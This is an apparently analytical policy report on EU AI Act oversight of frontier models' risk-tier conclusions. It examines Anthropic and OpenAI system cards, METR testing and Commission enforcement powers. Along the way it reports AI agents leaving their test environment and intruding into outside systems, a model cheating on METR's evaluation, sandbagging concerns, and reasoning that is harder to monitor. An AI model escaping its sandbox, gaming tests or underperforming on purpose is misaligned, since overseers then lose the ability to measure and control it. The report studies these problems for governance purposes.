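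In the update, OpenAI would have had to reconsider two risks. For cyber offence, the agents had found and used an unknown flaw, which is harder than exploiting the known flaws in a benchmark. OpenAI would have needed to establish how much of the attack GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out alone, perhaps by running it in a sealed copy of the same network. If only the unreleased model could find the flaw, the below-tier conclusion for GPT-5.6 Sol might still have held. For loss of control, the agents' willingness to leave their test environment would have mattered even if the attack had required little skill. OpenAI would also have had to attach any records of the agents' actions that materially affected understanding of these risks.

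**The unreleased model** needed no Model Report, because OpenAI had not placed it on the market. Under the Code, OpenAI still had to assess the model's risks during development, and could keep developing or using it only if OpenAI found those risks acceptable. If OpenAI later released the model, its first Model Report would have to take the intrusion into account.

Whether the AI Act itself reaches that far is disputed. The Next Web writes that the Article 55 duties apply once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI described the model chiefly responsible as an internal research model. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same question. Hardwareluxx, however, reports that a Commission official told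 Euronews the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

The Code separately requires a provider to send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI publicly attributed the intrusion to its agents on 21 July, so its report would have been due no later than 26 July. The provider can analyse root causes later, but must finish within 60 days of resolving the incident.

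Commission officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* confirmed that OpenAI had briefed them before going public. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also writes that OpenAI disclosed the intrusion to the AI Office and argues that the Act made it reportable. A briefing is not necessarily a formal incident report, and the OpenAI report that a Commission spokesperson has confirmed is about the wiki.

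The intrusion could also have affected other providers' reports, because an incident involving a "similar model" is a ground for an update. The Code defines similarity by what a provider can learn about a model's capabilities, tendencies and available resources, and the models can come from different companies. After the intrusion, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx reports that the models got in through weak passwords or systems that required no login, not through newly discovered flaws. Those cases would be weak evidence that a model had reached a high cyber tier, but they would bear on whether Anthropic could still justify its conclusions about loss of control.

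## What do providers' published safety reports show?

The AI Office receives Model Reports in confidence, so outsiders can only judge below-tier conclusions from what companies choose to publish. System cards usually include the company's conclusion and part of its reasoning. If a card omits something, the company may still have done that work and described it to the AI Office.

### What the public can read

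At least two signatories have published documents that describe how they follow the Code across their models. OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic has its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's framework covers both the Code and California's frontier AI law, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users have direct access to Mythos.

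OpenAI also published its own account of how its practice fits the Code, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), on 31 July, two days before the Commission gained the power to fine providers. OpenAI points to its pre-release testing with outside experts, its system cards, and its work with the American and British government institutes that test AI. It describes its frameworks as a way to turn principles into decisions about risk assessment, safeguards, model reporting and incidents.

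It develops only one example, cybersecurity, where OpenAI tries to reduce misuse while giving legitimate defenders access to its most advanced cyber models. Access affects whether a risk is acceptable, because the danger of a hacking tool depends on who has it. But OpenAI doesn't mention a risk tier, a safety margin or any model's test results, so a reader can't tell whether the policies it describes are enough for a particular model. OpenAI also doesn't mention the Hugging Face intrusion, which it had attributed to its own agents ten days earlier. OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a help page for customers, refers readers to the same account and to the Frontier Governance Framework.

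System cards contain much more evidence. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. It has 16 pages on chemical and biological tests, about ten on the model's ability to do AI research, and less than one on whether the model might have sandbagged in tests of dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic also publishes a redacted report that covers the risks from several of its models together. *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This is closer to the "detailed justification" in a Model Report than a list of test scores is, because a critic can challenge one claim and see which others depend on it.

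The summaries of Model Reports that the Code sometimes requires providers to publish are harder to identify, because the Code doesn't prescribe a title or format for them. Anthropic publishes short summaries of its models on its Transparency Hub. The one for Claude Opus 4.7 includes details such as the release date and how to access the model, and refers readers to the system card for its capabilities. This may not be the kind of summary the Code requires. A system card might serve the purpose better, because the required summary must describe the risk assessment's results and the safeguards.

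### Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could do the work of the experts whose scarcity, in Anthropic's view, limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

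Anthropic's argument about CB-2 for Opus 5.5 relies on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in that model.

An argument from disqualifying weaknesses can be convincing without a numerical margin. Suppose that developing a new pathogen requires someone to notice that a promising design is failing and abandon it. A model that never does this can't replace an expert, even if it gets a perfect score on a virology exam. But the argument fails if the model's users can make up for the weakness, as a government weapons programme with its own scientists might.

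It also fails if better elicitation would remove the weakness. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic partly attributed that model's limits in biology to unproductive checking of its own work and a tendency to over-engineer. Testers could try to correct both with clearer instructions, or with software that stops the model from repeatedly checking the same step. The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card doesn't describe any such attempt, so a reader can't tell from the summary alone whether the weaknesses come from the model or from how Anthropic tested it.

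Any doubt about Mythos 5.1 also carries over to Opus 5.5 through the comparison. Anthropic wrote that it held its judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". If there is a 10% chance that Mythos 5.1 is at CB-2, and Opus 5.5 is about as capable, the chance for Opus 5.5 can't be much lower than 10% without new evidence. Anthropic's summary gives no such probability for either model.

A conclusion that a model falls below a risk tier also depends on where the provider sets the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of an earlier Anthropic system card, thezvi objects that Anthropic narrowed its description of the novel-weapons threat from models that significantly help threat actors to models that can replace scarce experts. Anthropic called this change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card. thezvi argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach,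 and disputes that a lack of top experts is the only obstacle worth counting.

A model might let a team of competent biologists finish a two-year project in six months, yet be unable to replace the one exceptional scientist they need. It would meet the older description but not the newer one. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, may have been a real example. Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

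Anthropic can answer that a tier focused on the main obstacle reflects the danger better than a vague phrase like "significantly help". This argument is reasonable if Anthropic is right about the obstacle. The Code allows a provider to redefine a tier in its Framework if it records the change and the reasons for it. The August *Risk Report* lists updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research among recent changes to Anthropic's policy.

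Anthropic argues that the remaining risk is acceptable because of the same expanded biological safeguards it applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These safeguards have to work even if the conclusion about CB-2 is correct, because the model has reached CB-1 and could help someone make a known weapon.

### Has AI doubled the speed of AI research?

Anthropic also concluded that Opus 5.5 was below the risk tier for AI research and development. It found that the model was "far from substituting" for the company's scientists and engineers, and that internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development".

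This is more precise than the conclusion about weapons because it contains a number, but each word before the number narrows the claim. "Sustained" excludes a brief burst of progress. "AI-attributable" excludes progress that comes from hiring more people or buying more computers, which can change the result. Suppose a company's research is moving at 2.4 times its earlier pace. If staff and computing power account for a factor of 1.5, AI accounts for 2.4 ÷ 1.5 = 1.6, which is below the threshold. If they account for only 1.1, AI accounts for about 2.2, which is above it. An official would need to see how Anthropic separated AI's contribution from the others.

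The executive summary doesn't give Anthropic's own estimate of the acceleration. Anthropic could truthfully write the same sentence whether it had measured a factor of 1.2, well below 2, or 1.9, just under it.

Ordinary tests are of little help here. thezvi complained in the review of Opus 5 that the model scored too high on Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to show how capable it was, and that Anthropic was now relying on impressions. For Mythos 5.1, however, Anthropic also used an internal benchmark called CoBench, several measures of research speed, the model's position on a long-term capability trend, and a description of where the model fell short of human researchers.

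One advantage of measuring the actual pace of research, rather than using a benchmark, is that no model can saturate it. But a company learns how much a model speeds up its work only after people have used the model for a while, and any below-tier conclusion has to be ready before release.

METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 for Anthropic before its release and considered two separate questions. The first was whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic while Opus 5.5 was being developed, and the second was whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research now. The first question is mostly about earlier models, so a provider needs to answer the second to show that its new model is below the tier.

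METR had API access to the model for 10 business days, half the period the Code gives as an example. METR used five tasks, including a constrained version of an AI research contest and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to reason about.

Anthropic wrote that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR was more cautious, saying that it did not aim to verify Anthropic's compliance with any particular threshold and did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. The two statements are compatible, because a finding is consistent with any conclusion it does not contradict. But METR used the word "dramatically" rather than a number, so its result supports "less than 2×" more weakly than a reader of Anthropic's summary might assume.

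The arrangement was unpaid, which removes one source of financial dependence. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers can't see what Anthropic changed, if anything.

### An inconclusive result on manipulation

Anthropic admits doubt most clearly about harmful manipulation by Mythos 5.1. The company tested how well a helpful-only version of the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the campaign's targets were simulated.

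Both reasons are sound, but they have different implications. Simulated targets could make the score too high or too low, since nobody knows whether a program that plays a voter is easier to persuade than a real voter. A saturated test can't measure ability above a certain point. That point may be too low to indicate real danger, but saturation could equally hide how far the model is above the threshold.

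An inconclusive result can't support a claim that the model is below Tier 2. If Tier 2 is Anthropic's highest tier for manipulation, Anthropic would need further evidence to conclude, as the Code requires, that the model is below it. Anthropic could run the test on real volunteers, or it could treat the model as if it had reached Tier 2, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks, and then show that the model was below a higher tier.

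Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 on the same kind of test, but more capable than Opus 5. If the result for Mythos 5.1 is inconclusive, a slightly lower score does little to show whether Opus 5.5 is below the risk tier.

### Margins for safeguards and margins for capability

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" in its summary of Opus 5.5's cyber tests. The model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card, though Anthropic wrote that it saw no indication that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. Because of the model's cyber capabilities, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce the number of harmless requests that its filters block.

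This is a margin in case safeguards fail, so it helps show that the risk is acceptable but doesn't make a below-tier conclusion more certain. Anthropic also sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic's case for accepting the cyber risk therefore seems to depend heavily on these controls.

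Google, by contrast, defines its margin in terms of the capability itself, with alert thresholds set below the critical level. ConductAtlas reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Readers learn more from this than from "below the tier", but they would also need the score and both thresholds to know how much of the margin was left.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5

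The best-documented outside judgement of an OpenAI model is METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the Critical level for self-improvement. METR relied on other evidence because it could not make a robust estimate of the model's time horizon after the model cheated.

METR had better access than a short test through the public product would have given it. OpenAI provided the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI also supplied setup instructions for its coding software and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. Reading outputs and reasoning is still only AL1, the lowest level on Charnock and colleagues' scale, although OpenAI shared more information than AL1 involves.

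METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post because it drew on sensitive information. This gave OpenAI more control than a chance to suggest edits would have, because the company could block the post. METR disclosed the arrangement at the top of the post, so readers can at least take it into account.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats the safety results of GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for those of GPT-5.5 Pro. The two share the same underlying model, but the Pro setting uses additional computation in parallel while it works on an answer.

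The ordinary and Pro versions of GPT-5.5 could therefore fall in different tiers. Suppose the ordinary version solves a hacking task in 20% of attempts. If the Pro setting made eight independent attempts and could recognise a success, it would solve the task 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, of the time. If a tier began at 50%, only the Pro version would reach it. OpenAI partly accounts for this by testing GPT-5.5 Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed. In a Model Report, OpenAI would have to explain why it judged separate testing unnecessary for each risk on which it tested only the ordinary version.

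### The same questions side by side

The table compares four findings. Its last row is an inference from each argument, not a list of conditions that the companies have set.

| | Opus 5.5: novel weapons | Opus 5.5: AI research | Mythos 5.1: manipulation | GPT-5.6 Sol: self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding** | Below CB-2 | No sustained 2× acceleration due to AI | Inconclusive for Tier 2 | Below Critical, according to METR |
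| **Elicitation** | Not described in the executive summary | Internal measures of research pace, plus METR's five tasks | Helpful-only version, simulated targets | Railfree version, with setup advice from OpenAI |
| **Margin** | No figure in the summary; argument from weaknesses | No figure in the summary for the distance below 2× | None shown; the score was in the Tier 2 range | No robust figure, because of cheating |
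| **Main reason given** | Can't replace scarce experts; biological safeguards remain | Far from replacing Anthropic's researchers | The test was too easy and involved no real people | Can't fully automate AI research |
| **Outside tester** | None named in that part of the summary | METR, 10 business days | None named for this result | METR, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| **What would change it** | Better elicitation removes the weaknesses | AI's share of the acceleration reaches 2× | A harder test, or one with real people | A reliable measurement on long projects |

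The reports are weakest on the safety margin, since none of the four findings comes with a figure that would let a reader calculate how wrong the tests could be before the conclusion changed. The reasons behind the findings are easier to locate, and both companies are fairly open about who tested AI research capabilities and on what terms.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have large safety teams and have published system cards for years, so their documents are favourable examples that don't represent what the other signatories produce.

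### What is missing, and from where?

Some of these gaps may exist only in what Anthropic has published. Anthropic could have calculated a margin for CB-2 and put it in the Model Report. It could have a figure for the acceleration of its research that it doesn't want competitors to see. It may also have had outside help with biology. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it ran most of the tests itself. It adds that external evaluators also tested versions of the model with and without safety training, and that their input contributed to its decisions about systemic risks and the launch.

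More disclosure wouldn't fill other gaps. The manipulation test would still be saturated even if Anthropic published every transcript. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would still depend on how METR counted the cheating, and its work on Opus 5.5 would still consist of five tasks. The AI Office could find better evidence in the Model Reports only if someone had run other tests.

A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the company could answer an official's question from its existing records. Anthropic could probably work out from its files how far below 2× the acceleration was, but not whether the campaign would have persuaded real voters, unless it has also run a trial with people.

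Companies can reduce the second kind of gap but can't eliminate it. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic acknowledges that current evaluations can't identify every potential failure before deployment. The August *Risk Report* lists several ways its argument about misalignment could be wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or they might change suddenly as they grow larger.

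These resemble the failure conditions that a Model Report must contain, but they would be hard to apply. An official can't easily check whether models recognise tests "more often than Anthropic believes" without knowing what Anthropic believes. A limit on how often the model mentions a test in its reasoning across a fixed set of realistic tasks would be much easier to apply.

Anthropic's conclusions have changed between reports. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. Less than six weeks later, in the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure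 of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

That revision also shows a weakness of arguing by comparison. If Anthropic's view of the earlier model becomes less favourable, every later conclusion that rests on it must be reviewed. A comparison can also omit relevant differences. thezvi accepted that a model about as capable as Mythos should fall below the same thresholds, but only if its lower price and higher speed didn't change the answer. A lower price lets a misuser make more attempts, even if each is no more likely to succeed.

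### Have the reports improved since 2025?

The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of eight developers found that five mentioned no elicitation techniques in their reports. The 2026 documents do reasonably well by that standard. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of its model in its manipulation tests, and OpenAI gave METR a version that appears to have lacked the usual safeguards.

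Anthropic and OpenAI may already have been among the three that mentioned some techniques, so this doesn't show that the industry has improved. The count also depends more on whether a company mentions a technique than on how well it used it. A company that writes "we used a helpful-only model" would be counted, although the Code expects the provider to show that its testers tried as hard as the misusers in its risk scenarios.

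The other baseline, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), hosted by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares company practice with the safety and security measures in the third draft of the Code. The comparison helps answer the objection that a requirement is unrealistic, because it can show that companies already carry out the measure voluntarily. It is less useful for judging a below-tier conclusion, because two companies can both have a policy of testing for biological risks when one tests for a day and the other runs a trial with hundreds of people.

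Stelling and colleagues used a draft of the Code that differs from the final version, so a new mapping would have to use the final wording. To measure progress, it would also have to cover the same companies and record, for each conclusion, the size of the margin and how much time outside testers had.

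## Who checks the justification, and what can follow from a weak one?

The AI Office receives every Model Report but doesn't approve it before release, so people will often already be using a model by the time officials question its below-tier conclusion. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

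The earlier cyber example shows what each power could achieve. The provider's tier began at 60% on a set of hacking tasks, and its model scored 41%. Adding every allowance for error raised the score to 63%, but combining the allowances with a formula meant for random errors raised it only to 54%. Suppose the provider reported 54% and concluded that the model was below the tier.

### Asking for the calculation

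Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request the documents a provider drew up to comply with Article 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In the example, officials could ask for the calculation and see that the provider had let upward shifts cancel each other out. They could also ask for more test transcripts. With 30 random samples instead of five, the chance of seeing a fault that spoiled one attempt in ten would rise from about 41% to about 96%.

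Each request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. These fines make it riskier to hide a result than to argue badly. To punish a weak argument, officials have to show that it fell short of what the law requires. But if they had asked for every test result and the provider left out one on which the model scored 58%, they would only have to show that the answer was incomplete.

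### Testing the model again

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, because documents can't show what a better test would have found. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may do so if the provider's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The second ground doesn't require missing information, so the AI Office could retest a model whose Model Report was complete.

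Officials can ask for much more access than outside evaluators usually get. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets them request access to the model's parameters and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during use. They may ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. With the parameters, they could fine-tune the model, which is the most promising known remedy for sandbagging. They can also make the provider switch off logging so it can't see their questions.

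Suppose officials fine-tuned the model in the example, gave it better tools and got a score of 62%. The provider could no longer claim that the model was below the tier, but it wouldn't necessarily have broken the law, because it might have used the best methods available at the time. If officials instead got 41%, as the provider had, the result would support the provider's conclusion only to the extent that they had tried methods the provider hadn't.

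The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests. It must consider any contracts they had with the provider, or with another provider, over at least the previous 12 months, but such contracts don't automatically disqualify them. A ban would shrink an already small pool, since evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research gained much of their experience testing models for the companies that make them.

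### Restricting the model and fining the provider

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

A milder remedy for a doubtful conclusion would be to treat the model as if it had reached the tier. The provider in the example would add the safeguards that its Framework already outlines for models at 60% or above, without anyone having to agree on the model's true score. The provider could offer to do this itself, and the Commission can make a provider's commitments legally binding and reopen a closed case if the provider breaks them.

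The European Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the case is urgent, for example because there is a risk of serious damage to health. It must also make a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. A poorly explained margin would probably not be enough. The case for urgency would be much stronger if researchers showed that the model could shut down hospital networks.

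Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The breach must be intentional or negligent, and the size of the fine depends on the breach's nature, gravity and duration, according to Mondaq. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for information or obstructs an evaluation.

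### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in their dealings with the AI Office, which makes this date more credible. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already quoted a Commission spokesman on the requests on 26 August. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

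The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91, which covers the models themselves, has no voluntary version and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Mondaq explains that simple requests are voluntary for certain AI *systems*, such as products that a company builds on its own model. The title probably means only that the Commission sent the requests without adopting a formal decision.

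More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety, and about 20 got questions about copyright and training data. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

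According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission's safety questions covered how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, how they follow up on the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release.

The published accounts don't mention questions about risk tiers or safety margins, but the questions about evaluators could still expose a weak below-tier conclusion. In the biological-weapons example, an outside evaluator recommended a laboratory trial, and the company promised to start one within two months of release. If the company received these questions six months later, it would have to tell officials whether it had kept that promise. The Commission also sent companies guidance on carrying out outside evaluations. Virkkunen said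 that testing advanced models takes considerable expertise and enough time.

In November, the Commission followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are closer to the contents of a Model Report, because an incident that changes a provider's risk assessment is likely to require an updated report.

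The AI Office is not publicly known to have retested a model, opened a formal proceeding or imposed a fine under these powers. In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

### When does a weak justification break the law?

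A signatory with a poor justification is liable only if it has breached the AI Act itself. An official would normally check compliance against the Code first, but a provider that departed from the Code could still argue that it had adequately assessed and reduced the risk in some other way.

Whether a provider departed from the Code often depends on what "appropriate" and "state of the art" mean. An appropriate measure must be suitable and necessary for its purpose, and a state-of-the-art method must go beyond common industry practice.

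In the cyber example, the formula that gave 54% is unsuitable because it lets upward shifts cancel out, and the margin has to allow for those shifts. The provider could argue that this formula is as good as any other because the Code doesn't specify one, but that argument is weak, especially if officials interpret the Code by its purpose, as they should under the Code.

The 58% calculation would be much harder to challenge. An official might prefer a wider margin, but a provider with good evidence for its expected shifts could defend 58% as appropriate. The Code allows more than one reasonable answer, so the official would have to find a flaw in the evidence or the method.

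Whether elicitation was state of the art also depends on when it was done. If a provider finished testing in March and researchers published a much better technique in May, the provider's work could still have been state of the art in March, so its original conclusion might not be a breach. The conclusion would become harder to defend if the provider ignored the new technique, because better evaluation methods can be a reason to update the Model Report.

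The records that Measure 10.1 requires, including the provider's reasons for choosing its methods, can help settle such disputes. A note written when the team rejected fine-tuning, explaining why, would be better evidence than one written after officials started asking questions. It could also help the provider show that it hadn't been negligent.

The same records can count against a provider. If they show that a manager used the formula after an engineer warned that it understated the risk, the provider would struggle to call it an honest mistake. Providers must keep the records for at least ten years, whereas the Commission's time limit for imposing a fine is five years according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

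### The judgements behind a score

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access to documents and models isn't enough. Companies also decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. In her view, these choices are partly value judgements, but companies present them as technical details and don't have to disclose them as decisions.

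One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task but didn't want to. Such a choice can determine which tier a model falls in. Suppose a model solves 30 out of 100 tasks, refuses 25 and fails 45:

| How the tester counts refusals | Score |
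|---|---|
| As failures | 30% |
| Leaves them out | 40% |
| As successes | 55% |

If the tier begins at 50%, the model is below it under two of the methods and above it under the third. OpenAI chose the cautious method because it would rather overestimate the model's ability than miss a dangerous capability. Another company could prefer to risk underestimating the model's ability and describe its choice as an ordinary scoring rule.

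The Code already deals with this example fairly well. Measure 7.3 requires the provider to explain how it scored each evaluation, so the AI Office should learn how the provider counted refusals. But the provider doesn't have to point out that another method would have put the model above the tier.

Martino Lena also points to OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Under Measure 7.2, a provider would have to justify such a decision in its Model Report. Martino Lena accepts that the Code requires some justifications of this kind, but objects that it lets providers decide how much to justify and what counts as adequate.

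Her criticism is strongest on when to stop testing. Two companies could both report a score of 41%. One might have decided in advance to stop once a week of extra work added less than a point. The other might have stopped because its launch date had arrived, although its score had risen four points in the last week. Their Model Reports could look very similar. The decision to stop is arguably one of the key decisions a provider must record, but the Code isn't explicit about this, and officials would have to think of asking for the record.

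Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which providers make such judgements, from risk identification to monitoring after release. Each provider would state what it had decided at each point and why. The AI Office wouldn't prescribe the answers, but it could see which providers were outliers. For example, a provider might write "we stop testing when two weeks of further work add less than one point", and an official could compare that rule with other providers' rules and with the provider's own test records.

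In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) makes a related proposal for test results. He wants every Model Report to include a standard summary of the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods and the statistical tests, because free-form reports are hard to compare. His summary would show how long a company spent on elicitation, but Martino Lena's list would also show why it stopped when it did.

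Providers could fill in either document with stock phrases, but the AI Office can ask follow-up questions. People who work with providers can also report possible violations to it through a secure whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An employee who knew that testing had been cut short to meet a launch date could tell officials which records to request.

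### Can the AI Office test models itself?

A few months before the enforcement powers began, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that the EU still couldn't get hands-on access to frontier models without such offers. Article 92 solves the legal part of this problem, but the AI Office also needs people and equipment.

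The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A report by Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found that the projected staffing and budget looked inadequate, and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

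The Commission is expanding its technical capacity. In September it told reporters that it was building secure test environments for the most advanced models and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment. It has also appointed Professor Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to support its model testing, and has invited bids for technical assistance that includes evaluating AI agents.

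The AI Office doesn't need to retest every model and could start with models just below a tier, models with surprising scores, and models from companies whose answers don't match their records. Its expertise in cybersecurity should make claims about hacking easier to check than claims about biological weapons, where a convincing test may require virologists, a laboratory and hundreds of volunteers. For the biological claims, it will probably have to rely heavily on appointed experts and the provider's data.
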